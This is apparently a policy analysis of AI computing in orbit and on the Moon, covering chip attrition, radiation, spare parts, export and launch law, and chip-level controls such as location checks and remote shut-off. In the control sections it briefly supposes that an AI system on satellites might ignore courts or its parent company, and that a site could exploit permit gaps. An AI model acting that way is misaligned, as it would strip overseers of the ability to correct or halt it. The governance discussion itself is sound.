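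Forethought's model also favours orbit by retiring chips after five years both there and on Earth. An operator on Earth could keep using them, while one in orbit may no longer have a working satellite to run them in. Forethought counts no confirmed losses to debris in about 27,000 satellite-years of Starlink, SpaceX's internet network. But Starmind satellites would be much bigger targets, as the astronautics professor Hugh Lewis points out in Scientific American's *SpaceX's targeted $1.75-trillion valuation rests on engineering that hasn't happened yet*.

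Forethought expects little computing in orbit before 2030. In its slow scenario, SpaceX launches about 4 gigawatts during 2031, after companies have built perhaps 100 gigawatts of data centres on Earth by 2030. In its fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts are in orbit by the end of 2030, which would take more than 10,000 launches a year. Current American approvals allow Starship 145 launches a year, enough for about half a gigawatt, and it has never flown more than five times in a year. Mediasat cites an analyst's forecast of 5 gigawatts in orbit by 2028, which would take nearly 1,400 Starship loads at Forethought's mass per gigawatt.

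Google thinks orbital clusters could become feasible around 2035 if launch prices fall to about $200 per kilogram, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*.

The first large orbital systems will probably run trained models, because laser links between satellites are too slow for the fast data exchange that training needs. Google hopes for 1 to 2 terabits a second between a pair of satellites flying close together, while a single B200 exchanges more than 14 terabits a second with neighbouring GPUs. A Starmind satellite can run inference without such links, because a large model can fit on its 72 processors. A government that imposed an embargo in the next few years because it was worried about training would therefore find very little training capacity beyond Earth.

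### What space does to chips

The 9% annual loss that Forethought assumes comes from a data centre on Earth, so it leaves out the effects of radiation in orbit. The accumulated dose slowly changes how transistors behave, and a single particle can flip bits in memory or trigger a short circuit called latch-up, which can destroy a chip unless the power is cut quickly.

The accumulated radiation dose looks manageable at an altitude of 550 km, where a chip behind 10 mm of aluminium receives about 150 rads a year (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). In a proton beam, the memory of Google's Trillium processor first behaved irregularly at 2,000 rads, which corresponds to about 13 years in that orbit. The processor had suffered no permanent fault at 15,000 rads. At 800 km the dose is 1,000 to 2,000 rads a year, so the memory could start to behave irregularly within one or two years. China's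 Chang'e-4 lander measured a dose equivalent to about 12 rads a year on the Moon, and NASA's Curiosity rover measured about 8 on Mars, so accumulated dose would be less of a problem at a site on either.

The effects of single particles are harder to judge. Forethought estimates 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable memory errors per processor per year. Across 100,000 processors, that is one error every one to nine hours, which would be a nuisance for training and negligible for inference. Latch-up is the bigger unknown, and tests with proton beams reveal little about the effects of the heavier particles in cosmic rays, which are more common beyond Earth's magnetic field. *Moonshot?*, from the French bank Natixis, argues that radiation would destroy so many processors that operators would have to launch far more satellites every year to keep capacity constant. Forethought includes no such losses, and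 nobody has flown enough processors to settle the matter.

Google's satellite has only four processors, too few to establish how often processors fail in orbit. If 9% failed each year, there would be a 69% chance that all four survived the first year. Even if 30% failed each year, the chance would be 24%. One Starmind satellite would be far more informative because it has 72 processors and would lose six or seven of them in a year at the 9% rate.

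Parts other than the processors may fail first. In 2017 Hewlett Packard Enterprise sent an ordinary server to the space station for nearly two years. The processors kept working, but nine of its 20 solid-state drives reportedly failed. The cheap silicon solar cells that Forethought assumes lose about 8% of their output a year. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, adds that ultraviolet light wears out radiators. Tokos also cites a calculation that one orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet of radiators, which at Forethought's rates would cool a very large data centre of 130 to 170 megawatts.

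### Spares for the space station and for Mars

The space station has the longest record of keeping complex machinery running beyond Earth, and it has relied on regular deliveries and skilled repair. In July 2010 a pump failed and the station lost half its cooling. The crew switched off equipment, and two astronauts needed three spacewalks to install a spare pump of about 350 kilograms that was already on board. The spare developed a fault after little more than three years, and the crew had to replace it too.

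In 2011 NASA engineers estimated that the International Space Station held about 13 tonnes of spares, with another 18 tonnes ready on the ground, and expected about 3 tonnes of parts to fail each year. By weight, the spares on board equal about four years of failures, but they would not last that long because the stock rarely matches the number of each part that fails. The engineers expected the station never to use most of its spares.

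A base on Mars would have to carry more spare parts than the station, since ships could reach it only every 26 months. At the station's failure rate, it would need six or seven tonnes of parts between launch windows, plus a much larger stock of spares for parts that might fail. In 2014 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled the one-way settlement proposed by Mars One, a Dutch company that wanted to send four settlers at a time. After 130 months, spare parts made up 62% of the mass brought from Earth. The team assumed that equipment was about as reliable as the station's and that the settlers could not make their own parts, so more reliable equipment or a good workshop would lower the figure. Much of the mass was for life support, which a robotic site would not need.

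A site full of AI chips would still need pumps, valves and power converters. About 3 tonnes of the 420-tonne International Space Station fails each year, or roughly 0.75% of its mass. A site with 100,000 processors would weigh about 4,000 tonnes if it needed as much hardware per kilowatt as Forethought's satellites. At the station's rate, about 30 tonnes of it would fail each year. The 9,000 processors that failed in the same year would weigh less than a tonne, even with their packaging.

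The comparison is crude because much of the station is inert structure and much of the site would be solar panels. But it suggests that a settlement would have to make many of its own pumps and pipes or import far more tonnes of them than of chips.

### How fast a cut-off site would shrink

A site that has lost its supplies begins with all the chips it had on that day. If it loses a fixed share r of its working chips each year, the share left after t years is

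(1 − r)ᵗ

If 9% of the remaining chips fail each year, half still work after 7.3 years and a tenth after 24. The table shows results for other failure rates, and for the case in which power or cooling failures also disable whole racks, including the chips in them that still work.

| Yearly loss | Where the rate comes from | Half left after | A tenth left after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Best-cooled racks of the Titan supercomputer, with repairs | 34 years | 114 years |
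| 5% | Illustration | 14 years | 45 years |
| 9% | Forethought | 7.3 years | 24 years |
| 14% | 9%, plus 5% of racks lost each year | 4.8 years | 16 years |
| 18% | 9%, plus 10% of racks lost each year | 3.5 years | 12 years |
| 22% | IBM's lower figure of 2% a month, with no repairs | 2.9 years | 9.5 years |

The longest times in the table are not credible for modern chips. They assume a constant failure rate, but chips fail more often as they age because current gradually moves the metal atoms in their fine wiring until a wire breaks. If the yearly loss started at 9% and rose by one percentage point each year, half the chips would fail in under six years and only a tenth would remain after about 14. The computers on the Voyager probes have worked for more than 45 years in deep space, but their circuits are thousands of times coarser than those in modern chips. A site could slow the wear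 by running its chips cooler and below full speed.

Failing solar panels would add little to the decline. Panels that lose 8% of their output a year fade slightly more slowly than the chips they power, so there is always enough electricity for the chips that still work. Cooling failures are more dangerous because one pump may serve a whole rack. A crew or capable robots could keep the annual loss closer to 9% by moving working processors out of a dead rack and stripping it for parts, but a satellite in orbit has neither.

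Unlike sites on the ground, satellites also need propellant to hold their height and avoid collisions. The thrusters on SpaceX's Starlink satellites have a rated life of five years. Most of an orbital data centre's chips would still work after five years, but the satellites would soon start to sink towards the atmosphere. They could last much longer only if someone refuelled them, and without a lunar industry the fuel would come from Earth.

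Storing spare chips is the simplest way to keep a site running longer without resupply. A site with 100,000 processors that loses 9,000 a year stays at full strength for about two years if it has 20,000 spares, and for five and a half years if it has 50,000. Its capacity declines once the spares run out, and with 50,000 it would take about 13 years in total to fall to half strength. This assumes that stored chips keep well, which is likely in dry, cold storage behind regolith.

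How much the decline matters depends on the work. A training run that took three months on the full stock would take six months on half of it, provided the software could cope with the failures. Running one copy of a large model may need only a single rack of 72 processors. Attrition alone would take more than 75 years to reduce 100,000 chips to that number, so the hardware would wear out with age long before the site ran short of chips. In absolute terms, then, an embargo might take a decade or two to have much effect on the frontier compute of a site that could repair its own power and cooling.

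### Keeping up with Earth, or with a halted Earth

In the relative sense, the site also has to be compared with developers who are still receiving new chips. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose a site matches the largest developer on Earth on the day its supplies stop, and then loses 9% of its chips a year. If g is the factor by which the frontier grows each year, the site's share of the frontier after t years is

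(0.91 / g)ᵗ

| Growth of Earth's frontier | Site's share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Falls to a tenth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 18% | 3% | 0.02% | 1.4 years |
| Doubling every year | 46% | 21% | 2% | 2.9 years |
| 20% a year | 76% | 58% | 25% | 8 years |
| None | 91% | 83% | 62% | 24 years |

If the frontier grows fivefold a year, the failure rate hardly matters. After a year, the site would have 18% of the frontier, or 20% if its chips never failed. The site could make up some of the difference by putting all its chips into one training run while developers on Earth divided theirs among many projects, but even a fivefold gain from doing so would offset only about one year of that growth.

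The growth rate may not last, because part of it has come from longer training runs and from companies devoting a larger share of their chips to a single run, and neither trend can continue indefinitely. Slower growth would give the site more time, but even if the frontier only doubled each year, the site's position relative to the frontier would fall to about a fifth of its starting level after two years.

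The result is very different if the frontier on Earth has stopped growing. Suppose governments agree to halt the growth of training runs because they think further progress is too dangerous, and they cut off supplies to a settlement that refuses to comply. After five years, the settlement still has 62% of the frontier, and it falls behind only because its own chips wear out. An embargo is therefore weakest when Earth is holding back, which is also when governments would worry most about a site that ignores the halt.

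Software makes this worse, because the site would need only to make its training methods about 10% more efficient each year to offset a 9% annual loss of chips. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing needed to reach a given performance fell by about a factor of three each year in the decade to 2023. That progress came from researchers worldwide using all their chips, and one isolated site would progress much more slowly. But if Earth had paused its research as well, the site would pull ahead at even a small fraction of that pace.

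The site would pose this danger only if it already had a large stock of chips when the embargo began. A site with 1% of the frontier's computing would stay near 1% during a halt and would need many years of better software to catch up. Forethought estimates that no site beyond Earth is likely to hold a large share before 2030, so a halt in the next few years would face little competition from space. The danger would also be smaller if the halt stopped training runs but not chip factories, because Earth could store the new chips and overtake the site soon after the halt ended. If governments closed the factories too, they would lose that reserve, and the site's existing chips would become a larger share of all the computing left.

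## Which controls on AI chips reach beyond Earth

A government can embargo a settlement only if it has legal power over whoever would send the supplies. Several American agencies have such power, but American law treats a rocket launch differently from a shipment abroad. The United States wrote its controls on AI chips mainly to keep the chips from China, and those controls barely restrict an American company that sends chips to its own site on the Moon.

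### Whose law applies

The basic law of space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined. Article II forbids countries to claim territory in space, so no settlement would stand on national soil, but two other articles would still tie it to a country. Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space and requires them to have "authorization and continuing supervision". Under Article VIII, the country that registers an object keeps "jurisdiction and control" over it and its personnel. An American satellite therefore stays under American law as it passes over Brazil, and an American judge can order its owner to switch it off.

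These rules are harder to apply once a settlement makes its own equipment. Article VIII gives a country jurisdiction over objects "launched into outer space". That covers a lunar fab's imported machines, but a processor made there from lunar silicon was never launched. The article also protects the ownership of things constructed on the Moon, but it doesn't put them under any country's jurisdiction. The company's home government could still regulate the company under Article VI but would have a weaker claim over the chip.

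Article VI also sets no standard for how strict the supervision must be, and it assigns supervision to the "appropriate" state without defining the word. If an American company registered its satellites in Luxembourg and launched them from New Zealand, all three governments might have a claim to be the appropriate state, or each might leave supervision to the others. Under Article XVI, a country can leave the treaty on a year's notice.

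Lawyers disagree about how much control governments will have over computers in orbit. In JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), Vishal Sharma warns that regulators will be unable to inspect, seize or shut them down. Lupi and de Sá e Frade, in *In orbit* (2026), see no such vacuum and expect operators to face overlapping rules from several governments, starting with the country of registry. Some laws don't depend on territory, such as the privacy laws described in D.C. Bar's *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?*, which protect a country's residents wherever a company processes their data.

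Both views can be right, because many laws apply to a satellite but no official can board one to enforce them. Sharma's claim is too strong for the Moon and Mars, though. Article XII opens every station there to representatives of other treaty members, subject to reciprocity and reasonable notice. Visitors could count a settlement's chips but would have no right to remove them.

### A launch is not an export

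American export controls work by licensing shipments. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, sending an item out of the United States "in any manner" is an export, with some exceptions. The first exception in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* is launching a spacecraft, payload or other item into space. The arms export rules contain the same exception, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*.

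Ground Based Space Matters' *ITAR and the FAA's Exclusive Licensing Jurisdiction* (2020) recounts that the government applied its arms-export rules to the first commercial launches, and that a committee of Congress found the result confusing and burdensome. In response, the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 created a single licensing system for launches, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now runs. Under the law, launching a payload does not in itself make it an export.

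SpaceX could therefore fly 100,000 Nvidia processors from Texas to the Moon without an export licence for the flight. If it launched from Norway, the export rules would apply because the chips would first have to leave the United States. The rules are strictest for Chinese buyers. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent need a licence for advanced chips at any destination outside the United States.

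The rules become unclear again after landing. They cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The Moon is not a country, so a sale of chips between two companies there may fall into none of these categories. Regulators have closed part of this gap for satellites by treating the transfer of registration, control or ownership of certain spacecraft to a foreigner as an export.

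The FAA could still stop a shipment of chips, because it reviews payloads before launch and can refuse one that would endanger national security or foreign policy interests. It would consult other agencies, but the FAA, an aviation regulator, would have to decide whether the chips posed such a danger.

In November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its controls from chips to the computing they provide. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips bound for a data centre "anywhere in the world" that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 processors, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 B200s. Five of SpaceX's planned satellites,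 with 72 newer processors each, would exceed it. The rule also applies to chips already delivered, because a foreign data centre needs permission if it later begins to sell such access.

Whether "anywhere in the world" includes orbit is unsettled. The licence requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers, so it would probably not cover a data centre that an American company launched from Florida, just as it would not cover one in Virginia.

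The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk says the department's lawyers concluded in the mid-2000s that it lacked this authority. A bill in Congress, the AI Overwatch Act, also aims to keep Chinese firms from using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026 that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

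### Seven places where Earth can act

Export is only one of the points at which a government or company on Earth could put pressure on a settlement. The table lists these points in order, from a chip's design to its daily use.

| Point of control | Who holds it | What a settlement needs to escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google; Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens for design software | Its own designers, or AI that can design chips, and a fab willing to make them |
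| Chip-making machines | ASML, Zeiss, and American and Japanese toolmakers, with their governments | The ability to make machines, parts and materials |
| Finished chips | Nvidia, TSMC, the memory makers; the US Commerce Department | A working fab, or a stockpile that lasts as long as the embargo |
| Launch | SpaceX and a few other rocket companies; the FAA and its foreign counterparts | A foreign rocket, or nothing left to import |
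| Communications | Owners of ground stations; the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and its counterparts | A friendly country with an antenna, or work that needs no customers on Earth |
| Software updates | Nvidia and other chip companies | A full copy of the software and the skill to maintain it |
| The parent company's money and staff | Owners, lenders and courts in the parent's home country | Income out of their reach, and a crew or robots that would disobey the parent |

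The control on design matters until a settlement has its own fab. Under the November rule, a chipmaker such as TSMC needs a licence to ship certain advanced chips to any destination if their designer lacks approved or authorised status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers based in Israel, among other countries, cannot qualify as authorised and have to obtain approval individually. A settlement with a fab could receive designs by radio, and export rules on technology would be hard to enforce against radio signals.

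The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American controls on chip-making equipment to some foreign-made products. The Match Act, also attached to the defence bill, would go further after a period of negotiation with allies. According to Eastland, an earlier version would have forbidden firms such as ASML to service restricted machines already in China, and the current one would require them to ask for American permission. A similar rule for a lunar fab would limit the parts its engineers could order and the help they could get by radio.

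An American company cannot easily avoid launch controls by moving abroad, because US law requires US citizens and companies to get an FAA licence even for launches from other countries. A foreign company launching from its own country needs only its own government's permission.

Communications matter most to a settlement that sells AI services to customers on Earth, because losing its ground stations would end its income. The Lowy Institute adds that adversaries could jam or hack the links. A site that trained models for its own use could go years without customers.

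Withholding software updates has a slower effect. Nvidia's processors run certain low-level software only if it carries the company's cryptographic signature, so a settlement could not easily replace it. The installed version would keep working, but the settlement would lose fixes for newly found faults and possibly some gains in speed.

Legal power over the parent company, the last row of the table, is currently the strongest control. A government can freeze the parent's bank accounts, fine it or prosecute its managers, and the managers can switch off the satellites from the ground. This control stops working only if the people or AI systems running the site no longer obey the parent.

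### From the data centre to the launch site

Leicht argued in August 2026 that computing in orbit would also change which officials have a say over AI. Many governments now share that power. A county or a state can put conditions on a data centre's land and electricity, California can regulate the developers based there, and the European Union can close its market to companies that break its rules. Protesters can delay construction. Most of this leverage depends on data centres having a fixed location.

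Leicht expects control of chips in orbit to pass to the FAA, the FCC and the authorities at a few launch sites. One such site is Starbase, SpaceX's company town in Texas, which has about 500 residents, more than 4,000 SpaceX workers and a SpaceX executive as its mayor. Federal officials are further from local voters, and neither agency works mainly on AI policy. Morgan Lewis' *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026) reports that in 2025 the FCC proposed to skip environmental reviews for operations in space, on the grounds that their effects occur entirely outside US jurisdiction. If the FCC adopts that view, companies may also use it to argue against conditions on AI.

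Morgan Lewis' *For Orbital Data Centers, NEPA Could Be the Next Frontier* (2026) describes a July 2026 petition that asked the FCC to pause its consideration of orbital data centres over this issue. The agency has room to set conditions. Its reviews of such applications take at least a year, and it usually authorises complex projects in stages, according to a legal analysis in National Law Review.

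Leicht calls for remote oversight and a shut-off system before the launches begin. He worries that otherwise, if the company or an AI system on the satellites ignored the courts, the government could only shoot down the satellites or hope that the company gave in. He wants the government to control the system, and for the greatest caution he suggests a dead man's switch, which would stop the chips unless they kept receiving a signal.

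Control of launch sites gives strong leverage over satellites in low orbit, because companies have to replace them about every five years and a constellation would gradually fail without new launches. It gives less leverage over a lunar site that makes its own solar panels and frames. The site would still need replacement processors from Earth, but these would weigh so little that another country's much smaller rocket and lander could in principle deliver them. The site would depend on chip suppliers long after it had stopped depending on Starbase.

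### Controls built into the chips

A shut-off like the one Leicht proposes would be a hardware-enabled control, a function in the chip or its low-level software that lets an outsider check or limit how the chip is used. Different versions would report where a chip is, record what kind of work it does, or stop it when a permit expires.

Location verification is the most mature of these controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that developers have demonstrated on Nvidia's H100. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

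Checking a chip's location by timing its replies would need changes to work on the Moon. A chip can delay its reply but cannot speed it up, so a reply that takes 2.6 seconds could come from the Moon or from a chip in the next building that waited. To confirm that chips launched for the Moon had arrived there, and had not gone to a buyer on Earth, an inspector would need a trusted server on the Moon.

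US lawmakers have moved towards requiring companies to track exported chips. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, in a version that did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off. By December, according to Eastland, the bill was set to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other companies had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software. Chips launched from Texas might escape the requirement if lawmakers do not count orbit as abroad.

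Remote shut-off is much less mature. Nvidia said in 2025 that its processors had no kill switches and should not have them. Beyond Earth, a switch that relies on regular permits sent by signal would also have to tolerate interruptions. The Sun can block contact with Mars for weeks, so permits there would have to last at least a month or so, and a site could use that time to do something forbidden.

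A remote off switch would be hard to remove from a satellite that nobody can visit, but easier to tamper with in a lunar workshop with a crew or capable robots. Hackers who stole the keys could shut down a whole constellation. The switch would also exist only in chips made on Earth, because a settlement with its own fab could leave it out.

### Restricting a fab beyond Earth

A government that wanted to preserve Earth's leverage could restrict the machines, the spare chips or the deliveries. Restricting the machines is simplest, but an American company could buy an EUV machine from ASML, receive it in Texas and launch it without an export licence for the flight. Congress would probably have to amend the 1984 launch law to close this gap, because the exemption for launches is in that statute as well as in the export rules. Without an amendment, the FAA could use its payload review to block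 the launch.

A control on sending EUV machines off Earth would be cheap and easy to enforce, because only ASML sells them and nobody has tried to send one. It would not affect factories on Earth, such as Terafab, the chip plant that Musk's companies plan, and settlements could still import finished chips. The control would also need to cover DUV machines, since the older kinds of chip they make might be enough for frontier compute in the absolute sense. That would require cooperation from Japan and eventually from China, whose own DUV machines are improving.

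A limit on stockpiles would shorten the time a settlement could run without new chips. A site with 100,000 processors and 50,000 spares might take 13 years to fall to half strength. If governments allowed it only one year's worth of spares, about 9,000 chips, it would take a little over eight. Mars would need a higher limit because ships rarely go there. However, a settlement could install its spares and report them as expansion, so a limit on spares would work only as part of a limit on total chips. Visits under Article XII could help to check the count.

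Governments could also attach conditions to each delivery, such as an inspection or a report on what the site had been training. The November rule offers a precedent, because it requires suppliers to collect records about a foreign data centre's customers. As with any partial embargo, the threat of withholding deliveries is strong only against a site whose operators want to expand it.

### Objections

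These controls would put a great deal of power in a few hands. Leicht makes this point about his own proposal and warns against hastily building a shut-off and handing it to an unconstrained executive. Recent American export policy shows how such discretion can go wrong. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including companies now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military firms. None had shipped by then. The approvals followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. A rule that required votes in Congress or the agreement of several countries would be harder to manipulate, though slower to use in an emergency.

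Rivals may also refuse to join. The National Security Data and Policy Institute's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026) describes China's Three-Body Computing Constellation as part of a wider military and intelligence strategy, so Beijing is unlikely to let Washington hold an off switch. Leicht also thinks countries such as Norway, Australia and Canada should build launch sites, partly to give companies an alternative to the United States. These sites would spread power more widely but also give companies a way around American launch controls.

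The objection is weaker for chip-making machines. China still buys most of its new ones abroad, so for some years a Chinese lunar fab would depend on the same suppliers as an American one. China also has leverage. Leicht notes that it has a near-monopoly on solar panels, which orbital data centres would need in enormous numbers.

Harm to settlers is a more serious problem, because a pump that cools processors may be the same model that circulates a crew's air or water. Withholding ordinary parts would hurt a site much faster than withholding processors, but it could kill people on Mars. Few governments would carry out such a threat, so settlers might not believe it. Article V of the Outer Space Treaty requires astronauts of different countries to give each other "all possible assistance", but no article obliges a government to keep selling spare parts. An embargo limited to AI processors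 and lithography machines would avoid most of the harm but would act more slowly. Governments could withhold everything from a settlement run only by robots, because it has no crew to protect.

Restrictions can also encourage the independence they are meant to prevent. Export controls gave China a strong reason to develop its own machines, and a settlement that expected an embargo would buy spares early and design its equipment for local repair. Governments on Earth could reduce that incentive by selling finished chips reliably while refusing to sell lithography machines. The settlement would then have little commercial reason to build a fab, which only a very large settlement could do anyway. But reliable sales would also let its stock of chips grow, so a government worried about a specific capability would have to limit sales from the start and accept that the settlement would have a stronger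 incentive to become self-sufficient.

### When one company owns the rockets, the satellites and the fab

Companies could hold this leverage as well as governments, because many settlements would get their supplies from a company. SpaceX already owns the rockets, the launch site and a leading AI developer. If it also made its own chips, it would control most of the supplies for its site on the Moon, and it would have no reason to cut itself off. But a competitor's settlement might depend on SpaceX for every delivery, and SpaceX could refuse to carry the competitor's chips without any government's involvement.

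Governments would then have to put pressure on the company. Existing chip controls offer little help, because they are mostly designed to address risks from foreign buyers. The November rule, for example, requires licences for chips sent to Singapore or Brazil but exempts buyers with an American headquarters if they file monthly reports. Pressure on an American company's lunar site would come mainly through FAA and FCC licences, the courts and the company's investors.

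Some of those investors are foreign governments. *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) reports that state-backed Gulf funds bought an estimated $15 billion to $17 billion of the $85 billion of shares that SpaceX sold to the public. LaRivee and Petit want closer review of foreign investment in American space companies and an examination of whether SpaceX is becoming a monopoly that national defence depends on. A stake of that size does not by itself give the funds control of the satellites.

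The American government also needs SpaceX to carry NASA's astronauts and launch many military satellites. If the FAA grounded the company's rockets to stop a shipment of chips, those missions would stop too, unless the agency blocked only the flights carrying the chips.

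## Plans and forecasts for chip-making beyond Earth

SpaceX, the most ambitious builder, plans to make nearly everything for its lunar satellites on the Moon except the chips. NASA and China have published dates for landings, power and habitats, but not for a chip factory. Forecasts of the later steps come mostly from people outside these organizations, and few include a calculation for chips.

### SpaceX's lunar factories

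SpaceX's filings describe a plan to extract aluminium, titanium and silicon from lunar regolith and make them into solar panels, radiators and satellite bodies. According to *'Pure insanity'* (Gerut, 2026), SpaceX would ship chips and some other materials from Earth. Jaret Matthews, whose company Astrolab builds lunar rovers, told Gerut that launching material from the Moon takes about a twentieth of the energy needed to launch it from Earth. He expects robots to do the work, because human labour on the Moon would be too expensive and dangerous.

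SpaceX wants a presence on the Moon because it believes this will enable "terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth", a phrase quoted in City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions*. At Forethought's figure of about 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt, a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of satellites would weigh about 41 million tonnes. SpaceX now launches about 2,500 tons a year, and Musk talks of launching a million tons a year with Starship and ultimately 10 million. Even 10 million tons of satellites would provide only about 240 gigawatts, so the company would need either much lighter satellites or material that never leaves the Moon.

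Chips are light enough to ship from Earth. A terawatt of processors like Nvidia's B200 would be a billion chips, weighing about 5,000 tonnes as bare silicon or 100,000 tonnes packaged. Metzger and colleagues estimate that one tonne reaches the lunar surface for every four that a rocket lifts into low orbit. At that ratio, a million tons of launches would land 250,000 tons, more than enough to carry the packaged chips. SpaceX could therefore carry out its entire lunar plan without needing to make processors on the Moon to save freight.

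SpaceX's formal warnings to investors are more cautious than Musk's own forecasts. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports that the company warned investors that orbital data centres and settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technologies and may never be profitable. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* lists delays to Starship as a key risk because they would also delay orbital AI computing. American law requires such warnings, and they protect the company from lawsuits, so they are not a forecast of failure. Musk told investors in August that the lunar factories would arrive "faster than you think" (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, 2026).

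Elon Musk has suggested that Optimus, the humanoid robot made by his car company Tesla, could become the first von Neumann machine, meaning one that can copy itself, according to Infobae's *El video que hace real el sueño de Elon Musk* (2026). He did not say how Optimus would obtain its own chips.

### Terafab

Musk's companies plan to make chips on Earth, in Texas. He announced the project, Terafab, in March 2026, as Carlson and Grush (2026) reported in *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas*. Its stated aim is to produce a terawatt of computing hardware a year, with one type of chip for Tesla's cars and robots and another for SpaceX's satellites. The Ukrainian finance site Minfin describes Terafab as a plan for self-reproducing factories on the Moon, but this contradicts SpaceX's filings.

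Making a terawatt of B200-class chips a year would take about 33 million wafers, or 2.8 million a month. That is around 280 times the initial output of TSMC's Arizona fab, not counting memory, which Musk also wants to make.

The site is in Grimes County, about 70 miles (110 kilometres) northwest of Houston. Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026) reports that SpaceX told the county in May that it would invest $55 billion, and perhaps as much as $119 billion. The first phase, worth $16.8 billion, was the largest non-residential building project to start in the United States in October, according to industry data in Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). It should create at least 3,000 jobs, about as many as TSMC's Arizona site has today.

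When SpaceX filed for its share sale, the Terafab contracts were much less advanced than the publicity. Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla's Terafab deal is far from done* (2026) quotes the filing, which describes only a "general framework" with Tesla. The two companies had not agreed on money, patents or how long they would cooperate, and neither Tesla nor the chipmaker Intel, which joined in April, was obliged to stay. As of October, Intel and Musk's companies had still not explained how they would work together. Musk says his companies will run the plant themselves, though TSMC might lease part of it.

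The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says* reports that a research plant in Austin should make a working test chip in May or June 2027, and that volume production should begin in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. Musk put "big error bars" on these dates. TSMC, with decades of experience, needed about four years to get its first Arizona fab into production, while Terafab would have two years. When an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered EUV machines, Musk only thanked ASML and other suppliers for speeding up deliveries.

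Even if Terafab works, SpaceX will still depend on ASML and be subject to American law. The project would also test how long a newcomer takes to learn chipmaking with plenty of money, imported machines and Intel's help, and a lunar fab would almost certainly take longer.

### NASA and China

NASA's moon-base programme could provide the cargo landings, electricity and communications that a lunar industry needs first. In November 2026 the agency chose eight companies, including SpaceX and Blue Origin, to compete over the next decade for delivery contracts worth up to $10 billion, according to Osmonbekov. It also awarded $1.3 billion to three companies for tasks such as testing communications, moving cargo and surveying the surface with drones. In 2028 a Starship is due to launch satellites to test communications between astronauts and mission control.

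Kovac reports that a permanent base with a nuclear reactor is due to be complete by 2032, but according to Osmonbekov's account of NASA's phases, the agency will only begin making the outpost livable after that year. The budget looks small for building an industry. At the current price of around $1 million per kilogram, $10 billion would land about 10 tonnes, slightly more than the 7.7 tonnes of Metzger and colleagues' first set of machines. At $10,000 per kilogram, it would land 1,000 tonnes, roughly the mass of a minimal fab.

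China plans to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030 and, with Russia, to complete a basic research station near the south pole by about 2035. Its Chang'e-8 mission, due around 2029, is to test making bricks from regolith, which is a first step in using local materials but far simpler than making a solar cell. Like NASA, China has published no plan for making chips on the Moon.

### Promised dates and what happened

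Space projects rarely meet their deadlines, and the length of past delays is a rough guide to how much to trust new deadlines.

| Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| First flight of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket (promised in 2011) | 2013 | Flew in February 2018 |
| Two cargo Starships on Mars (2017) | 2022 | None has flown there |
| Private passengers around the Moon on Starship (2018) | 2023 | The customer cancelled in 2024 |
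| NASA astronauts back on the Moon (2019) | 2024 | Now due in the late 2020s |
| Chinese return of lunar samples (early 2010s) | 2017 | Succeeded in December 2020 |
| Starship's first payloads (May 2026) | Second half of 2026 | Delivered 26 Starlink satellites in the third quarter |

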